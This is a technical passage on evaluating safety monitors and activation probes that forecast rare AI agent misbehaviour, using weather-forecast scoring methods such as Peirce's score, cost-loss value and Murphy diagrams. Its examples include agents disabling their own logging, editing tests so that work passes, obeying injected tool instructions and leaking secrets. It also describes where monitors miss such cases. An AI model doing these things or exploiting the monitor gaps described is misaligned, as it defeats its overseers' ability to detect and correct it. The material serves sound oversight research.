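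The equivalent number of runs is even less stable, because its denominator is an error that is close to zero for a good probe. With 100 prompts and ten runs each, the corrected squared error of Probe S has a standard error of 0.0043. Its 95% interval is about 0.004 to 0.021, so the equivalent number of runs could be anywhere from 5 to 24.

None of these intervals accounts for choices made on the test data. *Confidence Without Cause* reports the best AUROC from 28 layers, 0.760, without adjusting its interval for that selection. A developer who compares many layers should choose one on separate prompts before the test, and tune the baselines as thoroughly.

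## Scoring forecasts of rare behavior

In March 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. His forecasts for the first three months were correct on 96.6% of 2,803 occasions. G. K. Gilbert later pointed out that always forecasting no tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

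| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's forecasts did contain information. Tornadoes occurred on 28% of the occasions when Finley forecast one and on less than 1% of the others. The percentage correct did not show this because it was dominated by 2,680 easy, correct forecasts of no tornado.

Finley's critics proposed measures that give no credit for those easy successes. Gilbert subtracted the hits expected by chance, about 1.8, and divided the remaining hits by the number of occasions with a tornado or a tornado forecast, also minus 1.8, which gave 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false alarm rate from the share of tornadoes that were forecast, which gave 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. Meteorologists still use both measures, but Murphy found that the original papers had little direct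 influence and that later researchers reinvented much of what was in them. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses Peirce's score as its main yes-or-no measure, alongside proper scores for the probabilities.

Peirce's score works for AI monitors unchanged, but it implicitly assumes how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. A monitor maximizes the score by raising an alarm whenever the probability exceeds the base rate. If the base rate is 0.1%, this rule treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research center, adds that for rare events the score comes close to the hit rate alone.

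### A good probe with a skill of 2.4%

Probability forecasts of rare behavior can also get misleading scores. Suppose an agent disables its own logging in 0.1% of runs, and the 1% of prompts that a probe flags account for half of these cases. The probability of the behavior is then 0.0005 / 0.01 = 5% for the flagged prompts and 0.0005 / 0.99, or about 0.05%, for the rest. The first row of the table shows a probe that forecasts these values. Skill compares a probe's score with the score from always forecasting the base rate of 0.1%.

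| Forecast for flagged prompts | Forecast for the rest | Brier skill | Log skill | Events reached by reviewing 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 2.4% | 21% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.05% | −0.1% | 18% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.005% | 2.4% | 12% | 50% |
| 5% | 0 | 2.4% | minus infinity | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | −0.1% | minus infinity | 1% |

Reviewers who use this probe to choose prompts find half of the events by checking one prompt in a hundred, even though its Brier skill is only 2.4%. The skill is low because most of the Brier score comes from the events. Each event contributes a squared error between 0.90 and 1.00, since even the flagged prompts rarely lead to the behavior. If every prompt has exactly the probability that the probe gives it, no forecast could do better than 2.4%.

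The Brier score also gives too much weight to some mistakes here and too little to others. Doubling the forecast for flagged prompts removes all the skill, even though reviewers would still check the same prompts. The score barely changes if the forecast for the other 99% of prompts is cut to a tenth of its true value, but an operator would then expect far too few events among them.

The log score detects the second mistake, and it is usually the more informative of the two scores for rare behavior. This requires the evaluator to set the lower limit on forecasts, which prevents infinite penalties, well below the base rate. A limit of 0.001 is harmless for common behavior, but here it would raise the forecast for 99% of the prompts to twice the correct value.

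Some researchers go further and score only the ratio between the forecast and the true probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their score for a forecast f of a true probability p is

p/f − ln(p/f) − 1

This score is proper. If the true probability is 0.0005, a forecast ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and a forecast ten times too high gets 1.4. Squared error instead penalizes the high forecast 100 times as much as the low one. Wu and Hilton could use this score because they had measured the true probabilities with about four billion samples. With single runs, the score is extremely noisy, because one event after a forecast of 0.0005 adds 2,000 to the total.

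### The forecaster's dilemma

After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, Italy tried six scientists and an official for failing to warn the public. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter, but the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate a general fault in judging forecasts only after a disaster. If nobody checks the forecasts made before quiet days, always predicting disaster is a good strategy.

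Scoring forecasts only on the cases with the highest outcomes can favor a worse forecaster. In a simulation, one forecaster knew the center of the true distribution and forecast it, while an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. In the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, it was 2.12 for the first and 1.61 for the extremist. The extremist also had the better CRPS and log score in those cases, so using proper scores doesn't prevent the problem.

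A developer who reviews only the runs that caused harm makes the same mistake. On those runs, a monitor that assigns every run a 100% chance of harm gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while the calibrated probe from the logging example gets 0.95. Over all runs, the monitor scores 0.999 and the probe scores 0.00097.

The probe would also look badly biased. Its forecasts before an incident average about 2.5%, which seems 40 times too low, although every forecast is correct. Tichy (2023) explains why in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, using supermarket sales as an example. Items that sold no units must have had forecasts above zero, so their forecasts are always too high on average. The remedy is to group cases by forecast and then look at the outcomes, as a reliability diagram does.

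Even thorough incident reviews therefore can't verify a monitor. They can show that half of the incidents came from flagged prompts, but a monitor that flags every prompt would catch all of them. The evaluator also needs the forecasts for runs in which nothing happened. Lerch and colleagues found that the dilemma becomes less serious when outcomes are highly predictable, but that doesn't help much when the best available forecast of an event is 5%.

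### Weighted scores that stay proper

An evaluator may still want harmful outcomes to count for more. The obvious method is to multiply the score by a larger weight whenever harm occurs, but this makes a proper score improper. If harm counts w times as much as no harm, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is

f = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With a weight of 999, the best forecast for a true probability of 0.1% is 50%.

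For quantities, there is a valid alternative. Lerch and colleagues describe a threshold-weighted version of the CRPS:

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The weight w(x) depends on the threshold x and not on the outcome y. As with weighted severity levels, the score stays proper if the weight is never negative and the evaluator fixes it in advance. Suppose an operator cares only about runs in which an agent deletes at least ten files, and sets the weight to 1 from ten upwards and to 0 below. A run with three deletions still counts, because the score penalizes any probability the forecast gave to ten or more. This penalty stops a forecaster from always predicting disaster. In the simulation, a weight of this kind that covered only the top 5% of outcomes gave the good forecaster a score of 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

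An evaluator can use weights that depend on the outcome under a stricter condition, which *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) attributes to Holzmann and Klar. The evaluator must apply the same weight to the forecast distribution and rescale it to sum to 1 before scoring it. If the weight is 1 for ten or more deletions and 0 otherwise, the score measures only how well the forecast spreads probability within that range, not whether the range's total probability should have been 1% or 50%. Adding a Brier or log score for whether the outcome fell in the range measures the accuracy of that total.

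Researchers disagree about how much weighted scores help. In most of the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, significance tests identified the correct forecast no better with weighted scores than with ordinary ones. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in response that weighted scores are useful when a forecast is good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere. A monitor for mass deletions could easily fit that description, since its operator has no reason to care whether it distinguishes one deletion from two. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) provides software for several of these scores.

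The methods apply unchanged to forecasts of how much an agent will do, but they add nothing for yes-or-no behavior. The threshold-weighted score is then a multiple of the Brier score, and a forecast restricted to cases where the behavior occurs is always 1. For such behavior, the evaluator can instead emphasize the decision thresholds that matter, as Flores and colleagues do.

### Test sets with added bad cases

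Natural samples contain so few examples of a rare behavior that developers usually add more. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tested probes on 14 sets of conversations, each with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. A probe that learns its probabilities from a balanced set will greatly overstate how likely the behavior is in ordinary use.

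The correction uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A calibrated forecast combines the base rate with the evidence in the activation, and only the base rate has changed. If the share of bad cases is E in the enriched set and B in ordinary use, then

new odds = old odds × [B / (1 − B)] / [E / (1 − E)]

A forecast of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. In a balanced set, E / (1 − E) is 1, so with a base rate of 0.1%, the new odds are 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009. The corrected forecast is also about 0.009. A forecast of 0.99 becomes about 0.09, and 0.999 becomes 0.5. For a linear probe, this correction subtracts 6.9 from the constant b, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

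The test cases need reweighting as well. To estimate the Brier score in ordinary use from a balanced set, the evaluator converts the forecasts, then counts each bad case 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 times and each harmless case 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 times. Because the balanced set was selected by outcome, weighting by outcome undoes that selection and makes the score proper again. Wu and Hilton used the same principle to estimate rare probabilities. They drew inputs from a distribution that made the behavior more likely, then weighted each input by its probability in the original distribution divided by its probability in the new one.

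The odds correction assumes that the developer added cases because of their outcome. If the developer instead added prompts of a risky type, each prompt's behavior probability would stay the same, so a correct forecast for that prompt would still be correct. For example, tripling the share of very hard tasks in the test-editing example wouldn't change the 0.6 for group B1. Adjusting the odds in this case would introduce an error, though the evaluator would still have to reweight the prompt types.

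A more serious failure occurs when the added cases differ in kind from natural ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple linear probe missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts but 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long ones. Its false alarm rate was 1.05% on short coding requests and 0.5% on long ones.

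An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 86.31/1.05, or about 82, for short prompts, but by only 0.87/0.5, or about 1.7, for long ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, the probability of an attack after an alarm is 7.6% for short prompts and 0.17% for long ones. An evaluator who had added only short attacks would apply the 7.6% figure to both. The probability also depends on the choice of harmless cases. On legitimate cybersecurity questions, the same probe had a false alarm rate of 11.41%, which would lower the 7.6% to about 0.8%.

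For some behaviors, nobody has natural cases to compare with artificial ones. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that models playing a deceptive character, or trained to lie when they see a trigger, may not be deceiving anyone strategically. A detector could therefore catch every case of strategic deception and miss these responses, or the reverse. If the test set contains the wrong behavior, adjusting the odds won't correct the score.

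An evaluator can get some warning of this by training the probe on one kind of bad case and testing it on another. When Checkervarty ran this test on generated conversations, the median AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations but 0.80 for whether a reply followed the user's instructions. With samples that weren't generated for training, the figures were 0.87 and 0.59. A probe that works across known kinds of bad case may still fail on an unknown kind, but an AUROC of 0.59 is a good reason not to trust converted forecasts.

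### How many events are enough

The precision of a test on rare behavior depends mainly on the number of events, not the number of runs. Finley made 2,803 forecasts, but his 55% hit rate is based on only 51 tornadoes, so its 95% interval runs from about 41% to 68%. The table assumes that each event comes from a different prompt and that the probe flags half of the events.

| Events observed | Runs needed at a 0.1% base rate | 95% interval for the base rate | 95% interval for the share of events flagged |
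|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.05% to 0.18% | 19% to 81% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.08% to 0.12% | 40% to 60% |

About 100 events is a reasonable target for useful precision. Ten events can be enough to show that a probe is much better than chance, but not to tell whether it catches a quarter of the events or three quarters. With one run per prompt, a test set of 100 prompts, the size Kortukov and colleagues used for common behaviors, would have a 90% chance of containing no events.

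Showing that a probe has any skill takes fewer events. In the logging example, the probe's expected gain over the base rate reaches twice its standard error after about 31,000 runs with the Brier score and 12,000 with the log score. Even with 100,000 runs, the 95% interval for the Brier skill would be roughly 1.1% to 3.8%.

If no events occur in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the base rate is about 3/n. This is the same bound given earlier for a single prompt, applied to a whole population. For small p, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives np ≈ ln 20 ≈ 3. Seeing no events in 3,000 runs is therefore compatible with a base rate of 0.1%. The bound applies only if the runs are independent samples from the population of interest, which 3,000 runs that reuse 30 prompts are not. It also assumes that the judge would have recognized every event.

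The same rule applies to false alarms. If a probe raises none on 1,000 harmless cases, its false alarm rate could still be 0.3%. If the behavior occurs in 0.1% of cases, that rate would produce about three false alarms for every real event.

Deployed systems can need far lower rates of a behavior than any such test can establish. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Three million runs without the behavior would put an upper bound of one in a million on its base rate, which still allows a thousand occurrences per billion queries, or a thousand a day for a model that handles a billion queries daily.

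Jones and colleagues avoid the 3/n limit by using behavior probabilities instead of single outcomes. They calculate the probability for each test query, take the ten highest, and transform each one to −ln(−ln p). Under extreme value theory, these values should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

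The method assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the deployed ones. Most of the experiments used the probability of a specific text, calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. An evaluator can't do that for an agent that might disable its logging in many different ways, and would have to run each prompt repeatedly to estimate how likely the agent is to do so.

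## Judging whether a forecast supports useful alarms

A safety monitor has to turn each forecast into a decision, such as whether to send a run to a reviewer. Two operators using the same probe may need different decisions, because a missed incident can harm one far more than the other. Meteorologists face the same problem with weather warnings, and they use a cost-loss model to calculate a forecast's value to a particular user.

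### The cost-loss model

Suppose a review costs C and prevents a loss L if the run contains the behavior. If the behavior has probability p, the expected loss from skipping the review is pL. The review is therefore worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. An operator with calibrated forecasts should raise an alarm whenever the forecast exceeds C/L.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to the early twentieth century and lists ratios that researchers have estimated for real users of weather forecasts. These include 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. At a ratio of 0.03, it pays to act on a 4% chance of rain, so many alarms will be false even if the forecast probabilities are correct.

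Relative value measures how much of the possible saving a forecast achieves:

value = (E_constant − E_probe) / (E_constant − E_perfect)

Each E is an expected cost per run. E_constant is the cost of reviewing every run or of reviewing none, whichever is lower. E_perfect is the cost of reviewing only the runs that contain the behavior. The value is 0 for the best constant policy, 1 for perfect foresight, and negative if the operator would do better to ignore the probe.

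In the test-editing example, suppose a review takes 15 minutes (C) and an undetected edit causes 100 minutes of later work (L), so C/L is 0.15. The table gives times as fractions of L.

| Policy | Runs reviewed | Expected cost | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | none | 0.45 | −3.64 |
| Review everything | all | 0.15 | 0 |
| Probe S or Probe F | B1 and B2 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| True probabilities | A2, B1 and B2 | 0.1125 | 0.45 |
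| Perfect foresight | only runs with a test edit | 0.0675 | 1 |

Both probes forecast 0.1 for group A2, which is below the threshold, so nobody reviews that group even though a fifth of its runs contain an edit. Recalibration raises Probe S's forecast for the group to the correct 0.2, which raises the probe's value to 0.45. Recalibration can't help Probe F, which is already calibrated. The agent's irreducible uncertainty limits the value of any forecast made before the run to 0.45.

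The two probes are equally useful to this operator, although Probe S has the better Brier score. Other operators would notice a difference.

| C/L | True probabilities | Probe S | Probe F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |

Probe F has no value at the lowest and highest ratios because its forecasts are never below 0.1 or above 0.8. An operator who followed it would review everything at a ratio of 0.05 and nothing at 0.90.

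A forecast's value is highest when C/L equals the base rate, where always acting and never acting have the same expected expense. Richardson shows that this maximum value equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is Peirce's score. For both probes, it is 0.889 − 0.182 = 0.71.

A probe for rare behavior can be useful with almost no Brier skill, because the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold, and at most thresholds a user would seldom act on a forecast of a rare event. The calibrated probe in the logging example had a Brier skill of 2.4%, but its relative value is 0.49 for an operator whose C/L equals the base rate of 0.1%, and 0.40 for one whose C/L is 1%. Richardson reports the same contrast for forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which had a Brier skill of 0.06 and a maximum value of about 0.6.

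The choice of constant policy also matters. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) estimates the cost of using an activation-based monitor to check customer-service replies drafted by a language model. It assumes that reviewing a correct draft costs $0.42, that missing an error costs $50, and that 2% of drafts contain errors. Having no monitor would cost $1,000 per 1,000 queries, and the best monitor reduces that cost by 99.1%.

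On the same assumptions, reviewing every draft would cost only about $412, so monitors should be compared with that policy. The best monitor still saves about 98% by that comparison, but a poor monitor that cost $400 would appear to save 60% even though it was hardly better than reviewing everything.

### Murphy diagrams

A developer who doesn't know the operator's cost-loss ratio, or who is building a probe for several operators, can use a Murphy diagram, which plots the probe's average score at every ratio from 0 to 1. At ratio c, each false alarm scores 2c, each miss scores 2(1 − c), and each correct decision scores 0. The average score is twice the expected cost in excess of perfect foresight, with L set to 1. A miss adds 1 − c to that excess, rather than 1, because the operator would have paid c for the review even with perfect foresight.

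At a ratio of 0.15, the curve's height is 2 × (0.125 − 0.0675) = 0.115 for both probes and 0.09 for the true probabilities. As Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, the height at 0.5 is the share of cases on the wrong side of 0.5, which is 0.15 for both probes. The area under the curve is the Brier score. If one probe's curve is never above another's, the first probe is at least as good for every operator. This is true of Probe S compared with Probe F.

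A reliability diagram shows that two of Probe S's forecasts are wrong, but not which operators the errors affect. The Murphy diagram shows that the errors worsen decisions only for operators whose ratios are between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.6 and 0.8, where a wrong forecast falls on the wrong side of the threshold. For Probe F, the reliability diagram shows no fault, but the probe's Murphy curve is above that of the true probabilities at all ratios except those between 0.2 and 0.6.

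A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The curve and the area under it depend only on the order of the forecasts, so they are the same for Probe S and the true probabilities, even though at a ratio of 0.15 Probe S's forecast is 0.30 and the true probability is 0.45. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that when two probes are calibrated, their Murphy curves cross the same number of times as their ROC curves.

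When two Murphy curves cross, the better forecast depends on the user. In the solar flare comparison, Trinity College Dublin's curve was lower at ratios up to about 0.3, and the Korean agency's was clearly lower only above about 0.5. Someone who can protect expensive equipment with a cheap precaution has a low ratio, so they would do better with Trinity's forecasts.

For stronger flares, one forecaster gave only probabilities of 0 and 1. Its log score was infinite, but its curve in the Murphy diagram was the lowest of the four forecasts at most ratios. An evaluator can use Murphy diagrams for probes without modifying the method, provided they resample whole prompts when testing whether a gap between two curves could be due to chance.

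### Whether an alarm needs calibrated forecasts

It matters whether a score is a probability, even though an alarm only compares it with a threshold. Dividing all of Probe S's forecasts by ten would leave its AUROC unchanged, but at a threshold of 0.15 the probe would never raise an alarm, and its value would fall to −3.64.

But an operator with enough labeled runs could try other thresholds and find that one just above 0 works far better. That threshold triggers a review for every group except A1 and gives a value of 0.45, the same as recalibration. The objection is therefore correct for a single operator with a fixed cost-loss ratio and plenty of labels. Choosing a threshold this way amounts to calibrating the probe at one point, as Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, and Flores and colleagues both observe.

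The tuned threshold needs to change when the ratio C/L changes. If the cost of a review doubled, C/L would be 0.30 and group A2 would no longer be worth reviewing. Keeping the old threshold would cost 0.225 per run, compared with 0.20 for decisions based on the true probabilities. An operator with a calibrated probe would move the threshold to 0.30, while one with uncalibrated scores would have to retune it on the labeled runs.

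Tuning on the test data also makes results look too good. *GenCast* (2023) and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), two evaluations of AI weather models, try every available threshold for each cost-loss ratio and report the highest value. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value* calls this the potential value. The actual value can be lower if the sample used to choose the threshold was too small or conditions have since changed. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by calibrating their forecasts on data from February 1999 and measuring value from April to June.

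Many developers choose a threshold by fixing an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 5%, without considering costs. This method needs only a ranking and a set of harmless cases, but it can produce bad decisions. In the test-editing example, Probe S can flag only group B2 under a 5% limit, because adding B1 would raise the false alarm rate to 18%. At a C/L of 0.15, the expected cost is then 0.2375, which is worse than reviewing everything. Flagging only B2 is the right policy for an operator whose C/L is above 0.6.

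### High AUROC and low detection

A probe with a high AUROC may still fail as an alarm when false alarms are limited. Suppose a probe scores 10% of harmless cases above every harmful case and the other 90% below every harmful case. Its AUROC is 0.90, but at a 5% false alarm rate it catches no harmful cases, because the threshold has to be higher than all their scores.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao measured this gap in four settings. In each, Gao chose thresholds on one set of harmless cases and applied them to a separate test set. Gao aimed for 95% confidence that at most 5% of harmless cases (10% in a second version) would raise an alarm.

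| Setting | AUROC | Detected, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit | Actual false alarm rate, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| Refusals by Llama-3.2-3B | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 0.803 | 5% | 53% | 19% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 0.922 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | none |

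The monitors in the first two rows combine activations with text features, and the others use activations alone. The high-stakes setting tests detection rather than forecasting, because its labels describe the request. In AgentDojo, a Qwen2.5-7B agent reads a tool result that contains a malicious instruction, and the monitor forecasts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor forecasts whether a browser agent will fail at its task.

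The AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases, each with up to ten attempts. The monitor still failed, because a threshold that never triggers on a harmful case isn't useful. With 38 cases, the 95% upper bound on the true detection rate is about 8%.

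Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at both limits, and no setting reached it. That requirement wasn't based on costs, and some of these monitors do better under the cost-loss model. With the 5% limit, the refusal monitor caught 72% of cases and had an actual false alarm rate of 2.4%. For a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs, a monitor with those rates would have positive value at any C/L between about 0.3% and 23%, with a peak of 0.69. It would be very useful to an operator whose ratio is in the middle of that range. Gao didn't measure the cost of reviews or of blocking an agent, so the actual value of the monitors can't be calculated from the study.

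In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the source of the high-stakes data, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap at a stricter limit. At a 1% false alarm rate, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes requests, while the best language model monitor caught 55%. They conclude that probes suit a first stage whose alarms trigger further automatic analysis, where a false alarm rate of 20% to 40% may be acceptable. In cost-loss terms, C is then the small cost of calling another model, so the threshold should be low.

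Choosing a detector by AUROC can also mean rejecting one that detects more at an acceptable false alarm rate. When Gao trained a refusal monitor to perform well at false alarm rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%. The method isn't yet reliable, because Gao ran this test after seeing the earlier results, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

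### Certifying a false alarm rate

Gao's thresholds require a minimum number of harmless cases. The strictest threshold the data can support is the highest score among those cases. Its false alarm rate exceeds 5% only if every harmless case scores below the level that 5% of such cases exceed. For m independent cases, the chance of that is 0.95^m, which falls below 5% when m reaches 59. Keeping the chance of exceeding the limit below 5% takes 29 cases for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

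With more harmless cases, the evaluator can use a lower threshold and catch more of the behavior. Gao had 372 harmless requests, so could set the 5% threshold for refusals at the twelfth-highest score. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless task templates, too few for either limit, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao rightly didn't count the resulting false alarm rate of zero as a success.

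The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. The last-token AgentDojo monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases, nearly twice its 10% limit. Gao calculates that the chance of at least 14 false alarms would be 0.17% if the test cases had come from that population. A low overall rate can also hide a high rate on some tasks. At the 5% limit, a text-based monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks involving the messaging program Slack. All the harmful cases it caught were also in Slack tasks.

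### Choosing the unit of an alarm

An agent that takes ten steps gives the monitor ten chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a harmless task has a 5% false alarm rate and the steps are independent, 40% of harmless ten-step tasks will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With twenty steps, 64% will.

Real steps aren't independent, since they share most of their text. If the false alarms always occurred together, the rate over ten steps would stay at 5%, and if they never did, it would be 50%. The evaluator therefore can't calculate the rate per task from the rate per step, however many steps they test. They can measure it directly by taking the highest score in each harmless task and using those scores to set the threshold. This requires the 59 harmless cases to be 59 different tasks.

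*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes tests in which one AI agent repeatedly asks another for a secret, and a linear probe forecasts whether the next model call will leak it. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught 82% of the leaking calls in new episodes with Qwen3-32B. Only 38 of the 1,825 scored calls in those episodes leaked the secret, so if the probe flagged 5% of the harmless calls, about one alarm in four would be a real leak.

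That rate could be good for an operator who checks only the flagged message. But the episodes averaged about 20 scored calls, and Raghav found that halting an episode at the first alarm would stop most harmless episodes. Adding a second check by a text monitor didn't solve this.

The right unit is whatever each alarm causes the operator to review or stop. If an alarm sends one message to a reviewer, the unit is the message, and if it stops the task, the unit is the task, with a much larger C. Reruns also affect the choice of unit, because results for single attempts don't predict results for groups of attempts. Gao counted ten attempts as one case to represent a system that may retry a task. At the 5% limit, the text-based monitor caught 2 of 38 harmful cases. When each attempt was its own case and the threshold was reset, it caught 5 of 14.

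### Where the model fits monitors badly

The cost-loss model assumes that the operator can carry out as many reviews as seem worthwhile. But a safety team usually has a fixed number of reviewers, so only the order of the forecasts matters. If the team can review half the runs in the test-editing example, it should review groups B1 and B2 whichever forecast it uses, so recalibrating Probe S would not help.

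The baseline also changes, because reviewing everything is impossible. Reviewing a random half of the runs would cost 0.30 per run, and against that policy both probes have a value of 0.75 instead of 0.30. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, by Singh, Shah and Vickers, provides a method for medicine, where limited resources also restrict how many patients a hospital can treat after a prediction.

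Operators may not know L, especially if the harm has no market price, but they don't need an exact figure because the threshold depends only on the ratio. Richardson describes asking users to choose between a sure cost and a given chance of the worst outcome, and finding the probability at which they are indifferent. A monitor's developer can similarly ask the operator how likely sabotage would have to be before they would halt a run. If the operator answers with a range, such as 5% to 50%, the developer can compare the probes' Murphy curves over that range.

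This stops working for catastrophic losses. If C/L is one in a million, the operator could safely skip a review only when the probability is below one in a million. Establishing that for even a single group of prompts would take about three million clean runs. The operator's practical options are then to review every run or not to run the agent.

Reviewers can also miss the harm. Zhu and colleagues handle the equivalent problem in weather forecasting by splitting L into a part that action can prevent and a part it can't. The threshold becomes C divided by the preventable part. If reviewers catch 60% of test edits, the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, and group A2 is no longer worth reviewing.

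Both probes now lead to the same decisions as the true probabilities, and their relative value rises from 0.30 to 0.55. But the expected cost per run also rises, from 0.125 to 0.285. The harm that reviewers miss is the same under every policy, so it cancels out of the relative value. An evaluator should therefore report both the relative value and the expected cost.

Finally, false alarms may make reviewers less careful. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) describes a model in which people become less likely to act on warnings as the warning threshold is lowered and more alarms turn out to be false. For a C/L of 0.01 and people who are only mildly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold in one version of the model is about 0.30. Using this threshold instead of 0.01 cuts the expected cost by more than half.

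The size of that effect depends on an assumption about how people respond to false alarms, which Roulston and Smith say is poorly understood. A safety team could measure its reviewers' response by mixing known incidents into the review queue and checking whether reviewers miss more of them when false alarms are common. An alarm that halts the agent automatically needs no such correction.

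## Verifying a monitor that is already in use

Weather verification depends on three conditions: forecasts don't change the weather, the atmosphere follows the same physics every year, and nobody can use forecasts to choose tomorrow's weather. None of these conditions holds for a safety monitor in use. Its alarms stop runs, its users and the language model change, and developers may use its forecasts to choose what the model writes.

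### Outcomes that an alarm hides

When an alarm stops a run, nobody learns whether the agent would have shown the behavior. Suppose an operator stops every run for which Probe S forecasts more than 0.7, that is, all runs in groups B1 and B2. The table shows how the treatment of those runs changes the results.

| Treatment of stopped runs | Apparent base rate | Expected Brier score of Probe S |
|---|---|---|
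| True outcomes, if someone could see them | 0.45 | 0.1125 |
| Left out | 0.10 | 0.085 |
| Counted as harmless | 0.05 | 0.4525 |
| Counted as successful catches | 0.55 | 0.0525 |

Leaving out the stopped runs improves the score only because the remaining tasks are easier to forecast. Relative to the base rate of those tasks, the probe's skill is 0.056 instead of 0.55. Without the stopped runs, the operator also can't discover that the probe's forecast for B1 is too high. Counting the stopped runs as harmless makes the probe look worse than a constant forecast, while counting them as catches gives it a better score than a perfect forecast could get.

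If stopping depends only on the forecast, the completed runs still show the right frequencies for forecasts below the threshold. But if reviewers read the flagged runs and stop only the suspicious ones, the frequencies among the flagged runs that finish are biased. Suppose reviewers stop 90% of the B1 runs that would have edited a test and 20% of the others. Out of 100 runs, 6 with an edit and 32 without one remain. The observed frequency is then 16% instead of 60%, so the probe's forecasts look too high because the reviewers caught most of the edits.

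Hospitals have the same problem. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a system that forecasts a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care. A warning can lead doctors to give antibiotics, so nobody learns what would have happened under standard care. In a simulation in *Prediction under interventions* (2023), the true number of events among untreated patients was 0.988 times the number forecast. An evaluation that used only the patients who happened to stay untreated estimated this ratio as 1.214, so a nearly correct model seemed to underestimate the risk. Weighting the patients changed the estimate to 0.986.

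### Completing a random share of flagged runs

The same kind of weighting works for monitors. The evaluator picks some of the stopped runs at random and completes them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's environment. If the monitor flags and stops 100 runs and the evaluator completes 10 of them, each completed run represents ten stopped runs. If 4 of the 10 show the behavior, the evaluator estimates that 40 of the 100 would have shown it, with a wide 95% interval of 14 to 72.

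The evaluator divides each run's contribution to the score by the run's chance of being completed. Runs that raised no alarm are always completed, so they count once. In the test-editing example, completing a tenth of the flagged runs and weighting them by ten gives Probe S an expected Brier score of 0.1125 again. With 400 runs in total, the standard error is 0.029, compared with 0.012 if every run were completed.

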